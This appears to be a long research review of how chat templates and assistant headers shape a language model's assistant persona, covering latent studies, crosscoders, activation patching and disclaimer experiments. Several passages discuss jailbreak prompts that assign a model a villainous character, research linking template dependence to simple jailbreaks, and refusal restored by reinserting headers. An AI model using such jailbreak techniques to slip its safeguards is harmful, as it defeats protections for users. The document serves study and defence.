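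To see whether a character still carries something of the assistant, we can look at how often these latents are active without any steering. The table gives the percentage of samples for five of them:

| Layer | Effect of adding the latent | Assistant | Jamy | Jane | Robot | Poppy | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Speaker presents itself as an AI | 94.9 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 98.9 | 47.0 | 21.1 |
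| 9 | Speaker becomes an overeager assistant | 82.5 | 7.0 | 16.8 | 2.3 | 11.1 | 2.2 |
| 17 | Speaker comforts and validates the user | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| 17 | Speaker offers to help and chat | 85.4 | 8.4 | 28.5 | 69.3 | 14.2 | 0.1 |
| 22 | Speaker is Gemma, made by Google | 86.2 | 11.0 | 22.2 | 67.7 | 28.4 | 0.0 |

Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-played character keeps a core of the assistant and adds its own traits, whereas a character in a story lacks this core. On average, the latents for the assistant's habits are active in 82% of samples for the assistant and 57% for role-played characters. The drop varies widely by latent and by character. The latent for the overeager assistant is almost never active for the characters, while the one for offering help is often active for the robot but rarely for the janitor.

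I would give the most impressive-looking row, the one about comforting the user, little weight in judging this claim because the users in these samples are all expressing emotions.

Any kind listener would comfort a distressed user, so this latent may respond to the distress rather than to anything about the speaker. The identity rows are better evidence. A latent that makes a speaker present itself as an AI is active in 74% of samples for Jamy, a janitor, and 47% for Poppy, a dog, although nothing about either character calls for it.

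The contrast with stories is harder to interpret because the prompts differ more. Most of the user messages are the same for the assistant and the characters, but the stories begin with a request to write something, and nobody in that request is talking to the character. The latents could therefore be missing because of the request rather than because the model is narrating a character instead of playing one. A fairer comparison would use a request for a story in which the character replies to the same emotional remark.

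The entropy filter also adds to the contrast. A latent that is active in every assistant and role-play sample passes only if it is active in fewer than about 17% of the stories. The latent for presenting oneself as an AI, active in 21% of stories, has an $H$ of about 0.949 and barely passed. The filter would have discarded many assistant latents that carry over into stories, so "absent from stories" is too strong a claim about everything that makes up the assistant. But the filter can't explain the zeros in the table, which are far below the level it required.

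Steering gives some independent support. When Danilov and colleagues added the latents for the assistant's habits, all but one changed the assistant and the role-played characters but not characters in stories. They also tested 50 random directions in each of three layers. Of these 150 directions, 86 changed the text consistently enough to pass the same steering test, but none made a character more like an assistant. If random directions did this as often as the selected latents, three or four should have, so the control is useful but not conclusive evidence.

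The main pattern also holds in Llama 3.1 8B. Danilov and colleagues used the same messages and thresholds with independently trained autoencoders, and found nine latents for the assistant's identity or habits. These were active on average in 74% of assistant samples, 56% of role-play samples and at most 0.1% of stories. The pattern doesn't depend on the word "assistant" being in the header, since Llama's header contains it and Gemma's doesn't. However, the Llama test uses the same story prompts and entropy filter, so it has the same two problems.

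### Immersive Simulation Mode

Some latents have the opposite effect, and subtracting them brings the assistant back. Danilov and colleagues single out two at layer 9 in Gemma, which they associate with what they call Immersive Simulation Mode, where the model writes as a character rather than about one. When they subtracted both latents, the model tended to open with an assistant's preamble and then describe the character from outside.

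The two latents are active at different places. One is strongest at the last line break of the header and is active on only 1% to 3% of tokens, like a switch. The other stays on through stretches of a character's speech, covering 21% to 43% of tokens. Here is how often each one appears anywhere in a sample:

| Setting | Latent at the header | Latent in the speech |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7.7% | 4.3% |
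| Four characters | 90.8% to 100% | 45% to 100% |
| Story on request | 100% | 100% |
| Continuing a story, with no request | 20.5% | 100% |

The last row counts against the idea, suggested by the first three, that the latent at the header turns the mode on. When the model continues a story, the header latent is missing from about four samples in five, but the speech latent is active in all of them. The model can evidently enter the mode without the header latent. The template was still present in these samples, so they don't show what happens when the header is removed. Danilov and colleagues warn against treating either latent as necessary or sufficient.

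Llama has a similar latent at layer 15, active at the template tokens. It is never active in the single-turn assistant samples, but it can become active over a conversation. In a small test with 12 emotional openings, its activation started at zero and reached the level of role-played characters by the fourth turn. In 12 neutral conversations, it stayed negligible. The header has the same tokens at every turn, so the earlier conversation must cause the rise. In Gemma, the speech latent's activation was already high in the first reply to the emotional openings.

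### The system prompt, the word "you" and other headers

There is little evidence about whether assistant features are active in the system prompt, even though it often names or describes the assistant. The most direct finding is that OpenAI's latent is slightly active on the word "ChatGPT", but this covers only one latent and one word.

Three studies could have missed a latent specific to the system prompt because of the text they left out. Wang and colleagues ignored the system message when they ranked latents by how much bad-advice training had changed them. Vetter and colleagues also left it out, reasoning that it is a fixed instruction and doesn't reflect the model's behaviour. Danilov and colleagues counted "you" in the user's message but not in the sentence that assigns the character. These choices make sense for comparing models or speakers.

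There is indirect evidence that describing a character can activate features for it before any reply begins. Wang and colleagues measured a "toxic persona" latent on 15,000 jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of its restrictions. Some of these prompts give the model a new character to play. The latent's peak activation was higher on a randomly chosen prompt of this kind than on a random harmless prompt 96% of the time, and higher than on a random jailbreak without a character 93% of the time. The latent represents a villain rather than the assistant, but an ordinary description of the assistant could plausibly activate assistant features in the same way.

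There is slightly more evidence about the word "you" in the user's message. In Danilov and colleagues' data, 7, 19 and 8 of the surviving latents at the three layers are most active on this word. These appear to include two of the assistant-inducing latents, one for the assistant asking whether it can help and one for the assistant describing itself as a language model. OpenAI also found slight activity on "you". The word refers to whoever is about to reply, so information about that speaker is useful even before the header.

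Like OpenAI's latent, one from layer 15 of Qwen2.5 7B seems specific to the header. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, describes it as "the role label marking the assistant's turn". GPT-5 wrote that description, and the catalogue shows no texts on which the latent is active, so the description still needs to be checked. OpenAI also refers to Section 5.3.3 of *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues (2025), for observations that seem related.

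One latent in OpenAI's list suggests that assistant features can be active without a chat template. In ordinary text laid out as questions and answers, it responds to line breaks and the start of the answer, roughly where an assistant header would be in a chat template.

### Why a peak doesn't show that the header is necessary

Any feature that helps determine the first token of a reply should be strong at the last token of the header, whether the reply is a pirate's greeting or an assistant's. The tone and concept latents that accumulate at Gemma's last line break fit this expectation. An assistant feature that peaks there may simply be part of the preparation for any reply.

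Another limit is that Danilov and colleagues looked mainly at template tokens and pronouns, so they can't tell us whether the same latents are stronger on other words of the question or reply. They had good reasons for this choice, including earlier work in which the activation just before a reply predicted the emotion the model would express. OpenAI followed its latent through whole conversations, so its claim about the peak is better supported.

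A latent may have most of its effect away from its activation peak, even when that peak is genuine. Wang and colleagues noticed that their toxic persona latent was often strongest on tokens other than the most revealing ones in the passage. A weaker activation across hundreds of words could matter more than a strong one at the header.

The steering experiments don't show how much the header contributes, because OpenAI, Vetter and colleagues, and Danilov and colleagues all steered at every token. With a 30-token prompt and a 300-token reply, this means steering the last header token along with 29 other prompt tokens and all 300 reply tokens. If the reply becomes more assistant-like, the change at the header could be responsible for all of the effect or none of it. Steering at the header alone, and then at the reply alone, would show the effect of each.

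Danilov and colleagues do report one result that depends on where they steered. Three of the four latents that bring in the assistant as a commentator also did so after a character had already spoken, but only if the steering covered at least part of the next user message. Steering only from the header onwards would not have produced the effect in these cases.

Testing whether the feature is necessary requires removing it. In a preliminary check, Danilov and colleagues removed single latents, which rarely changed the behaviour they had linked to them. One reason they suggest is that an autoencoder often splits one property over several latents, so removing one leaves the others in place. Another is that the model can recompute the same information at a different token. If it does this for its representation of the assistant, erasing that representation from the header might change very little.

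## Swapping activations at template tokens between a base and a chat model

Unlike steering at every token, patching can isolate the header's contribution, because the researcher chooses which tokens' activations to copy. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues used patching to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They gave both versions the same text, including the template, and tested how much of the chat model's behaviour comes from its activations at the template tokens. They also trained a crosscoder, a dictionary of latents shared by both versions, to find out what chat training had changed.

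### How a crosscoder compares two models

At each token, the crosscoder receives two activations from the same layer, $h^{\text{base}}$ from the base model and $h^{\text{chat}}$ from the chat model. It combines them into a single strength for each latent $j$:

$$f_j = \max\big(0,\; e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\big),$$

where the vectors $e_j$ and the number $b_j$ are learned. The list of strengths is the shared code. The crosscoder then has to rebuild both activations from it, and for this each latent has two directions, one per model:

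$$h^{\text{base}} \approx b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

Suppose a latent has strength 4 at some token, and its chat direction has length 1 while its base direction has length 0.1. It adds a vector of length 4 to the rebuilt chat activation and one of length 0.4 to the rebuilt base activation, so it is evidently much more useful for describing the chat model.

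The relative norm turns this comparison of lengths into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right).$$

A latent scores 0.5 when its base and chat directions are equally long, and the latent in the example scores 0.95. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if it scores 0.9 or above, shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if it scores 0.1 or below. At 0.9, the base direction is a fifth as long as the chat direction, so a chat-only latent can still have a small base direction.

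### Why the first crosscoders found too many chat-only latents

The relative norm is useful only if a short base direction means that the base model lacks the concept. Earlier crosscoders often didn't meet this condition because they used an L1 penalty to keep the number of active latents small. For each latent, the penalty is its strength times the combined length of its two directions, $f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$.

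If a concept is present in the base model but weaker there, the penalty can outweigh the improvement in the rebuilt activation. Training then shrinks the base direction to zero, so a concept that both models have appears to exist only in the chat model.

The penalty is also the same for one shared latent as for two separate ones. A shared latent with strength 4 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 4 × (1 + 1) = 8. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are both active at strength 4 have a combined penalty of 4 + 4 = 8. The crosscoder can therefore split a shared concept into two latents, one of which will be listed as chat-only. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

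Their remedy was BatchTopK, a training method that keeps only the strongest latents, about 100 per token on average, and doesn't charge for length. The split version of a concept now takes up two of those places and the shared version only one. As a check, they also took each chat-only latent's chat direction and calculated what multiple of it best fits the base activations, then divided this by the best multiple for the chat activations. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is about as present in both. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents and used activations from layer 13 of 26:

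| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only latents with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 1 (0.7%) |

About two thirds of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents were false positives. The BatchTopK crosscoder's list is much shorter and almost entirely correct, though it may omit some. It can select a latent that helps a little with both models over one that helps a lot with the chat model alone, because it adds up the benefits across the two models. Minder and colleagues tried a version without this bias and found more chat-only latents, but the extra ones were again mostly split concepts.

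### Chat-only latents at template tokens

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the 134 chat-only latents (about 54) are active mostly on template tokens. This is a strikingly high concentration, because a Gemma conversation with a 30-token question and a 300-token reply has only eight template tokens, about 2% of the total.

Some of the difference between the two models at template tokens may have little to do with the assistant. The models presumably differ a lot at a turn delimiter simply because only the chat model has learned what the delimiter is for. The crosscoder needs latents to represent this difference, and a latent that only marks the end of a user's turn would count towards the 40% just as one for the assistant's identity would. It would help to know how many latents in the whole dictionary activate mostly on template tokens, since some shared latents may do so too.

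A separate L1 crosscoder for the same two models, trained without the chat template, had a smaller share of chat-only latents (265 of 16,384, compared with 3,176 of 73,728). Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing template may be part of the reason. But that crosscoder also had a smaller dictionary, and the L1 method's chat-only counts are unreliable, so I think the difference is weak evidence for this explanation.

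The 40% figure also comes from Gemma alone. Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on two Llama models, but some of Llama's template tokens have very different embeddings (the vectors fed into a model's first layer), so they replaced several of the template's markers with ordinary text, such as a row of hash signs. The Llama results confirmed that BatchTopK produces fewer false chat-only latents, but they provide little evidence about Llama's real template tokens.

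### Patching only the template tokens

The location of these latents doesn't show whether the activations there affect the reply, so Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two models. Both read the same conversation up to layer 13. The hybrid then takes

$$h_t^{\text{hybrid}} = \begin{cases} h_t^{\text{chat}} & \text{if } t \text{ is a template token,} \\ h_t^{\text{base}} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

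and the chat model's remaining layers compute the next-token predictions from these mixed activations. If the chat model's behaviour depended only on what its lower layers compute at template tokens, the hybrid would predict the same words as the chat model.

They measured the difference with the KL divergence, $\sum_i p_i \ln (p_i/q_i)$, which is 0 when two sets of predictions $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as they differ more. If $p$ gives two possible next words probabilities of 90% and 10%, and $q$ gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.37.

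The test used 512 conversations with replies written by the chat model. Every version read the same replies, so differences in wording can't explain the results. All the values below are distances from the full chat model's predictions:

| Activations and layers | Full response | Tokens 2 to 10 of the response |
|---|---|---|
| Base model throughout | 0.482 | 1.69 |
| Base activations at layer 13, then the chat model's layers | 0.282 | 1.047 |
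| The same, with chat activations at template tokens | 0.239 | 0.507 |
| Chat model throughout | 0 | 0 |

The second row is the baseline without patching. Adding chat activations at a few template tokens roughly halves the divergence at the start of the reply, from 1.047 to 0.507. This is good evidence that what the chat model computes at its template tokens strongly influences how the reply begins.

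The early measurement starts at the second token of the reply because the model predicts the first from the last header token, where the hybrid has the chat model's own activation. Including the first token would have overstated the effect of the template patch. The model predicts each later token from a token in the reply, where the hybrid has base activations. The improvement must therefore come through attention, as the upper layers draw information from the template tokens into the reply.

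Over the full response, the divergence falls by only about 15%, and part of that drop comes from the first few words. Assuming a typical response is 300 tokens long and every token counts equally, the divergence after the tenth token falls from about 0.26 to 0.23, or roughly a tenth. The result is similar for 200 or 500 tokens. Most of the remaining difference later in the reply must come from activations at other tokens, such as those in the question and the reply itself.

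This makes sense, since an opening like "Certainly! Here are some tips" makes the rest of a reply easier to predict and can provide some of the information that the header provided at the start. The base model is also much closer to the chat model over the full response (0.482) than over the early tokens (1.69).

The input includes the full template in every row of the table. The patch adds the effect of chat training at those tokens, so the mere presence of the word "model" or the turn delimiters can't explain the fall from 1.047 to 0.507. However, the upper layers belong to the chat model in both rows, so these results don't show what the template does when all the layers come from a base model.

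### What the patch carries with it

The patch copies any information about being an assistant, along with whatever else the header encodes by layer 13, such as the topic, the best format for the answer and whether the model should refuse. If a user asks for a packing list, the hybrid might come closer to the chat model simply because the patched header encodes that the answer should start with a list.

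The experiment tests whether the chat model's activations at the template tokens are sufficient, not whether the tokens alone are. These activations are partly sufficient at the start of a reply and much less so later. Testing whether they are necessary would require the opposite swap, with base activations at the template tokens and chat activations everywhere else.

Another useful comparison would be to patch the same number of ordinary tokens, such as the last eight words of the question. If that worked nearly as well, the header patch would be less distinctive. I expect patching the header to work better, but its position just before the reply could explain some of the advantage.

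Minder and colleagues also used the hybrid method to test their latents. They took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms in the BatchTopK crosscoder and divided them into a more chat-specific half and a less chat-specific half. For each half, they replaced the latents' base directions with their chat directions in the base activations:

$$h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\,(d_j^{\text{chat}} - d_j^{\text{base}}),$$

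with $S$ the chosen half. The more chat-specific half brought the predictions closer to the chat model's. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking latents by relative norm failed to pick out the more influential ones. This is a better reason to trust the BatchTopK dictionary than readable descriptions of its latents would be, since it connects the ranking with behaviour.

The template patch copies whole activations rather than chosen latents, so it includes what the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. Minder and colleagues found that this remainder still contains a lot of information about the chat model's behaviour. It is therefore unclear how much of the patch's effect comes from the roughly 54 latents that prefer template tokens.

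### A latent for personal questions

The KL divergence counts every difference between the models' predictions equally, whether it is a preference for bullet points, a polite opening or a claim to be an AI. We have to look at individual latents to find something closer to the assistant's identity.

One of the chat-only latents, number 2138, responds to personal questions. Its activation is 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and 15.7 on "When are people scared?" Only the first question asks about the model's own experience. The difference matters for a chat model because it can answer the second question directly, but answering the first requires some account of what the model is.

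The two questions differ only in their wording, so the template can't explain the gap between 57.1 and 15.7. A latent can therefore be specific to the chat model and still depend heavily on content. However, the latent still activates on the general question, and the two questions differ in tense as well as in whom they ask about. "When are you scared?" would be a closer match for "When are people scared?" Another useful test would be to ask a role-played character the personal question. A latent for the assistant's identity should respond differently when "you" refers to a pirate, whereas a latent for personal questions should respond in both cases.

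### New latents or new triggers

Chat training might create a new representation of the assistant, or it might make one the base model already has active in new contexts. A crosscoder can't distinguish the two, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a base model has a direction for "someone is asking this person about their life" that is active in magazine interviews. After chat training, the same direction also becomes active when a user asks the assistant how it feels. Only the chat model uses the direction in those conversations, so the crosscoder may learn a chat-only latent for them, even though the base model already had the direction.

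In 60% of the L1 crosscoder's 109 split pairs, the chat-only and base-only latents were mainly active in different contexts, despite having nearly the same direction. Minder and colleagues infer that the base and chat models encode some concepts in the same way but use them in different situations. OpenAI's assistant persona latent could be a similar case.

A chat-only latent at the header is therefore compatible with either account. The chat model has something at that token that the base model lacks there, but the base model may have it elsewhere. To decide between the accounts, a researcher would have to search for the same direction in the base model's activations on ordinary text, such as interviews and advice columns.

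These results all come from one layer of a model with about 2 billion parameters. Identity might depend on the template more in later layers, or less in larger models, which have more capacity to infer the speaker from the conversation.

### Refusal at the assistant header

Studies of refusal cover a wider range of models. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, argue that the safety behaviour of chat models relies too much on information gathered in the template region, the fixed text between the user's instruction and the start of the reply. They find this pattern in various models and link it to the success of simple jailbreaks. They also report promising results from detaching safety mechanisms from the template region. If that works reliably, the dependence comes from how developers train these models, and different training could reduce it.

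A chat model may refuse a harmful request at the start of its reply but continue a harmful reply that is already under way. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that reinserting the assistant header partway through such a reply often makes the model stop and refuse. The refusal rate rose above 95% in most of the well-aligned models they tested. In this experiment, the model computes the activations at the inserted tokens from the conversation so far, whereas Minder and colleagues copied activations from another model.

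Zhang and colleagues also trained probes to tell harmful replies from harmless ones, using activations at the inserted header. The probes were more than 99.5% accurate across several model families, including Llama, Gemma and gpt-oss, and did consistently better than probes on the last word of the reply. The role marker was often the best token to probe. In Llama 3.1 8B, header activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped before the reply began and became easier to separate as it grew longer.

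Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to training, in which refusals nearly always come directly after the header, so a fresh header puts the model back at the point where it has learned to refuse. In a DeepSeek model, the probe at the header still caught close to 100% of harmful replies, but inserting the header was less effective at making the model refuse.

Refusal and identity are still separate properties. A model playing a pirate can refuse a harmful request in pirate speech, and an assistant can give its name and maker without refusing anything. A probe that detects harmful content may work equally well for the pirate and the assistant. These studies do make it plausible that a header can collect information from earlier in the conversation and influence what follows, and an identity feature could use the same mechanism. But an identity feature may need less recomputing at each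 header, because "I am the assistant" can stay the same throughout a conversation, while a feature for "this request is harmful" has to change from one request to the next.

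## What changes when the template is removed

If a chat model needs its template to act as the assistant, removing the template should change how the model behaves. Maczan's study of "I'm just an AI" disclaimers is the most direct test so far. It compares small chat models with and without their templates, and also tests their base models on plain text for reference.

### Fewer disclaimers, more talk of feelings

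The eight pairs of models belong to the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. Maczan wrote 40 prompts: ten that ask about the model itself, ten that describe an unusual scenario, ten that let the model write whatever it wants, and ten textbook questions that serve as a control. For each pair, Maczan collected ten responses to each prompt in each of the three conditions, which gives 8 × 3 × 40 × 10 = 9,600 responses.

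Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each response contained a disclaimer (a denial of inner experience or of some ability) and whether it contained an experiential statement, such as "I feel" or "I wonder". It also scored how strongly the model referred to itself, from 0 to 2. Maczan checked 87 responses by hand and agreed with the judge on every disclaimer. He gives no agreement figure for experiential statements, which are harder to recognise than stock disclaimers.

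On the ten prompts about the model itself, the averages over the eight pairs were:

| | Base, plain text | Chat, plain text | Chat, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Experiential statements | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |
| Self-reference score (0 to 2) | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 |

In all eight chat models, removing the template made disclaimers rarer and experiential statements more common. With its template, Gemma 2 9B answered "What does it feel like to be you?" by saying that a large language model has no feelings. Without the template, it wrote about "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me".

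Disclaimers rise by 41 points, from 12 for the base model in plain text to 53 for the chat model in its template. The chat model's weights account for 24 of those points (12 to 36) and the template for the other 17 (36 to 53). For experiential statements, the weights add 9.5 points but the template takes away 14. A study that didn't test the chat model in plain text would find only the net drop of 4.5 points.

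The split into 24 and 17 points depends on changing the weights before adding the template. Maczan left out base models with the template. If those models had disclaimed 20% of the time, adding the template first would have accounted for 8 points, and then changing the weights would have accounted for the other 33.

The template also makes chat models talk about themselves more, which could account for much of the rise in disclaimers. Dividing the disclaimer rate by the self-reference score gives about 0.28 both with the template (0.53 / 1.90) and without it (0.36 / 1.27). This ratio is crude, because a score of 2 needn't mean twice as much self-reference as a score of 1. Increased self-reference doesn't explain the change in experiential statements, which the template makes rarer.

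These averages come from 800 responses per condition, but only ten different prompts, all written by one author. Ten other prompts might give quite different rates. Three of the eight chat models are from Qwen 2.5, so removing their template may also have removed Qwen's old default system message.

### A direction that brings the disclaimers back

For three of the chat models, Maczan computed a disclaimer direction, the average middle-layer activation when the model disclaims minus the average when it doesn't. He then added this direction at every generated token while the model ran without its template. The table gives the disclaimer rates, along with those from steering the same models inside the template:

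| Model | Plain text | Plain text, direction added | Template | Template, direction added | Template, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% | 70% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% | 90% | 65% |

Adding the direction in plain text brings the disclaimer rate almost exactly to its level with the template in Llama and Gemma, and past that level in Qwen. Maczan concludes that the direction is closely related to how the template produces disclaimers.

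That may be right, but the close match is weaker evidence than it looks. He chose the steering strength to keep the text coherent, and a different strength would have given a different rate. Steering along a direction made from disclaiming responses should also produce disclaimers whether or not the template works through that direction. A more informative test would measure how far the template alone moves the activations along this direction before the reply begins, when the reply's wording can't affect the result.

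Subtracting the direction while the template is in place is a rough test of whether the template's effect depends on it. In Llama this more than cancels the effect, while in Gemma it removes only 10 of the 23 points. In Qwen it removes 10 of 12 points, but subtracting a random direction removes 25, so the Qwen result doesn't show that the effect depends on this particular direction.

Maczan also computed a direction for experiential statements. Its cosine similarity with the disclaimer direction was between 0.17 and 0.44 in the three models, whereas a value of −1 would mean the two voices were opposite ends of one scale. The directions are therefore mostly separate, and what they share may just be talking about oneself. Subtracting the disclaimer direction reduced disclaimers and left experiential statements mostly unchanged. Adding the experiential direction made experiential statements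 more common in Llama and Gemma but not in Qwen, where there were too few examples to estimate the direction well. The template therefore seems to affect disclaimers and experiential statements separately.

To see where the chat model without its template lies overall, Maczan averaged the middle-layer activations in each condition and drew a line from the base model (0) to the chat model with its template (1). If $m$ is the average activation in a condition, the position of the plain-text chat model along this line is

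$$p = \frac{(m_{\text{plain}} - m_{\text{base}}) \cdot (m_{\text{template}} - m_{\text{base}})}{\|m_{\text{template}} - m_{\text{base}}\|^2}.$$

The mean over the eight pairs was 0.38, so by this measure a chat model in plain text is closer to its base model than to itself in the template. However, the averages reflect all differences between the conditions, including topic, length and style. The formula also measures only position along the line between the base-model and template averages, not distance from that line. With the base model at (0, 0) and the template condition at (10, 0), a plain-text average at (3.8, 20) would score 0.38 despite being far from both. Maczan treats the figure as supporting evidence only, which seems right. On the same scale, the chat model in plain text would be at 0.59 by disclaimer rate and 0.47 by self-reference score.

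### Another self, or the next lines of a document

Maczan describes the template as a switch between two voices in which a model refers to itself. But without a template, the chat model may be continuing the question as text instead of answering it, because a bare question resembles the text the model learned to continue before it was trained on templates.

"What does it feel like to be you?" could be the title of an essay or the first line of a poem, and Gemma's text about a river of data reads a lot like a poem. If it is one, the feelings it describes belong to a narrator, as they would to a character in a novel, and are not claims about the model itself.

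Maczan's other prompts support this reading. The last column shows how far the chat model in plain text has moved from the base model's self-reference score towards the score with the template:

| Kind of prompt | Base | Chat, plain text | Chat, template | Share of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the model itself | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 | 47% |
| Unusual scenario | 0.37 | 0.61 | 1.58 | 20% |
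| Free writing | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 8% |

Without its template, the chat model refers to itself hardly more than the base model does, unless the prompt asks directly about the model. In one of the scenarios, an alien species asks "you" to explain what you are. Inside the template, the model usually takes "you" to mean itself, but in plain text the same words could also be the opening of a science-fiction story.

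In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave sixteen chat models vague openings such as "Actually," with no template, and collected 256,000 texts. Llama models often wrote fiction, Qwen models wrote multiple-choice exam questions, and gpt-oss wrote mostly about programming and mathematics. When Kwon and Zou put "Let's think step by step." inside a template, which presents it as a message from someone who expects a reply, the models often asked what the user wanted to think through.

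Some of the assistant's habits remain without the template. Kwon and Zou found polite expressions such as "feel free to" and "let me know" in about 27% of these texts from Qwen and gpt-oss, but only 0.6% of those from DeepSeek. In 6.8% of the texts overall, the model got stuck repeating a phrase. One DeepSeek text repeated a data record in which "human" asks a mathematics question and "gpt" solves it. Here the model is continuing a document that has an assistant in it, so the same text can show both document continuation and assistant behavior.

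More evidence comes from a training experiment. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the same instructions in different formats and compared the scores on standard benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Base model | Trained and tested with template | Trained with template, tested without | Trained and tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 18.0% | 30.9% | 16.5% | 31.4% |
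| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 26.2% | 39.4% | 23.9% | 43.6% |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 25.6% | 16.5% | 30.5% | 12.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 54.1% | 48.7% | 48.8% | 51.0% |

Without the template, the model trained on it follows instructions and solves mathematics problems slightly worse than the base model, as we would expect if it had gone back to continuing text. Its coding score nearly doubles, but HumanEval gives the model the start of a function to complete, which is also a text-continuation task. A model that learned to answer plain instructions does well without a template (last column), so plain text isn't an obstacle in itself. Training ties the behaviour to whichever format it uses. These results come from one small model, though, and benchmark scores don't measure identity.

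Some effects of training don't depend on the format. Chat models in plain text disclaim three times as often as base models, and their general-knowledge scores fall below the base models' by the same amount with and without the template. These results rule out the strongest form of the document reading, in which a chat model without its template is just a base model.

Chat training may also have changed how the model predicts text that isn't the assistant's. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) finds that the assistant's preferences influence the user's turn and considers two explanations. Either the assistant is still a character simulated by a neutral text predictor but influences text beyond its own turns, or training has given the predictor itself these preferences. If the second explanation is right, a chat model that continues a story could give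 any narrator some of the assistant's views. In that case, traces of the assistant in plain text wouldn't show that the model is speaking as the assistant.

The judge could help separate the readings by sorting the plain-text responses into direct answers and continuations such as poems, stories and essays. Maczan's judge had a category for incoherent text but none for fiction. If experiential statements fell from 15% to about 1% among the direct answers, the document reading would explain nearly all of the change. If they stayed at 15%, the template would be suppressing statements the model otherwise produces when it answers. This test requires a completely bare format. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses "template removal" to mean replacing the template with five example exchanges between "User" and "Assistant", which would not meet that requirement.

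### More varied responses

Removing the template also makes a chat model's responses more varied. Yun and colleagues tested five chat models on nine tasks, including story completion, everyday questions and book recommendations. The bare instruction gave more varied responses than the full template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For most tasks they measured variety by turning each response into a vector that represents its meaning, then averaging 1 minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of responses to the same prompt. For Llama 3 8B on one set of story openings, this average doubled from 0.19 with the template to 0.38 without it.

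Kwon and Zou found a similar effect across models when they asked fourteen of them for a metaphor about time. With the template, the models mostly compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, they still wrote metaphors, but their comparisons were more varied and included a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

The document reading predicts more varied responses without the template, because a bare instruction can appear in many kinds of text, while a templated one has a single kind of reply. Yun and colleagues also found that the template makes the next word more predictable early in the response. This agrees with the patching results in Gemma, where activations at template tokens mostly influenced the first few words.

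Not all of the narrowing comes from the special tokens. Yun and colleagues tried replacing them with meaningless markers, then dropping the markers and keeping only the words "user" and "assistant". Both versions recovered some variety, but much less than removing every sign of a dialogue. A test that deletes only the special tokens will therefore underestimate the effect of the format as a whole. (Variety isn't a measure of identity either, since a model can call itself an assistant in many different ways.)

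### Differences that remain in plain text

Some differences between base and chat models barely depend on the template. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well 120 pairs of base and chat models predict people's decisions in games such as bargaining. When the base models got plain text prompts and the chat models got their own templates, the base model won 213 of 235 comparisons, or 9.7 for every loss. The base model won 5.0 comparisons for every loss when both got plain text, and 5.3 when both got the chat model's template.

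Shapira and colleagues ran the condition that Maczan left out, so they can attribute this advantage to the weights. The lower ratios do suggest that mixing the formats exaggerated it, although the comparisons may not all include the same pairs. A smaller check in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) gave a similar result. Qwen2.5 chat models agreed with a reference ordering better than their base models did in both formats, but the template made the margin much larger at two of the model sizes.

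Chat models also seem slightly easier to match with their relatives in plain text, though the difference could easily be chance. In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that uses models' responses to tell which of 305 models are related, for example by fine-tuning. Leaving out the templates raised its accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the scores varied by about 5 points between repeated runs. A real difference would make sense if plain text brought out what a chat model shares with its base model.

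Removing only part of a template can also leave the distinction between the model's own messages and others in place. Without the empty reasoning blocks, Qwen3.8-27B stopped claiming most of its earlier messages as its own when reasoning was off, but not when it was on. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* finds a matching difference inside the model. The activations on a message's text distinguished the model's own messages at only 9 of 64 layers with reasoning off, and at 51 with it on.

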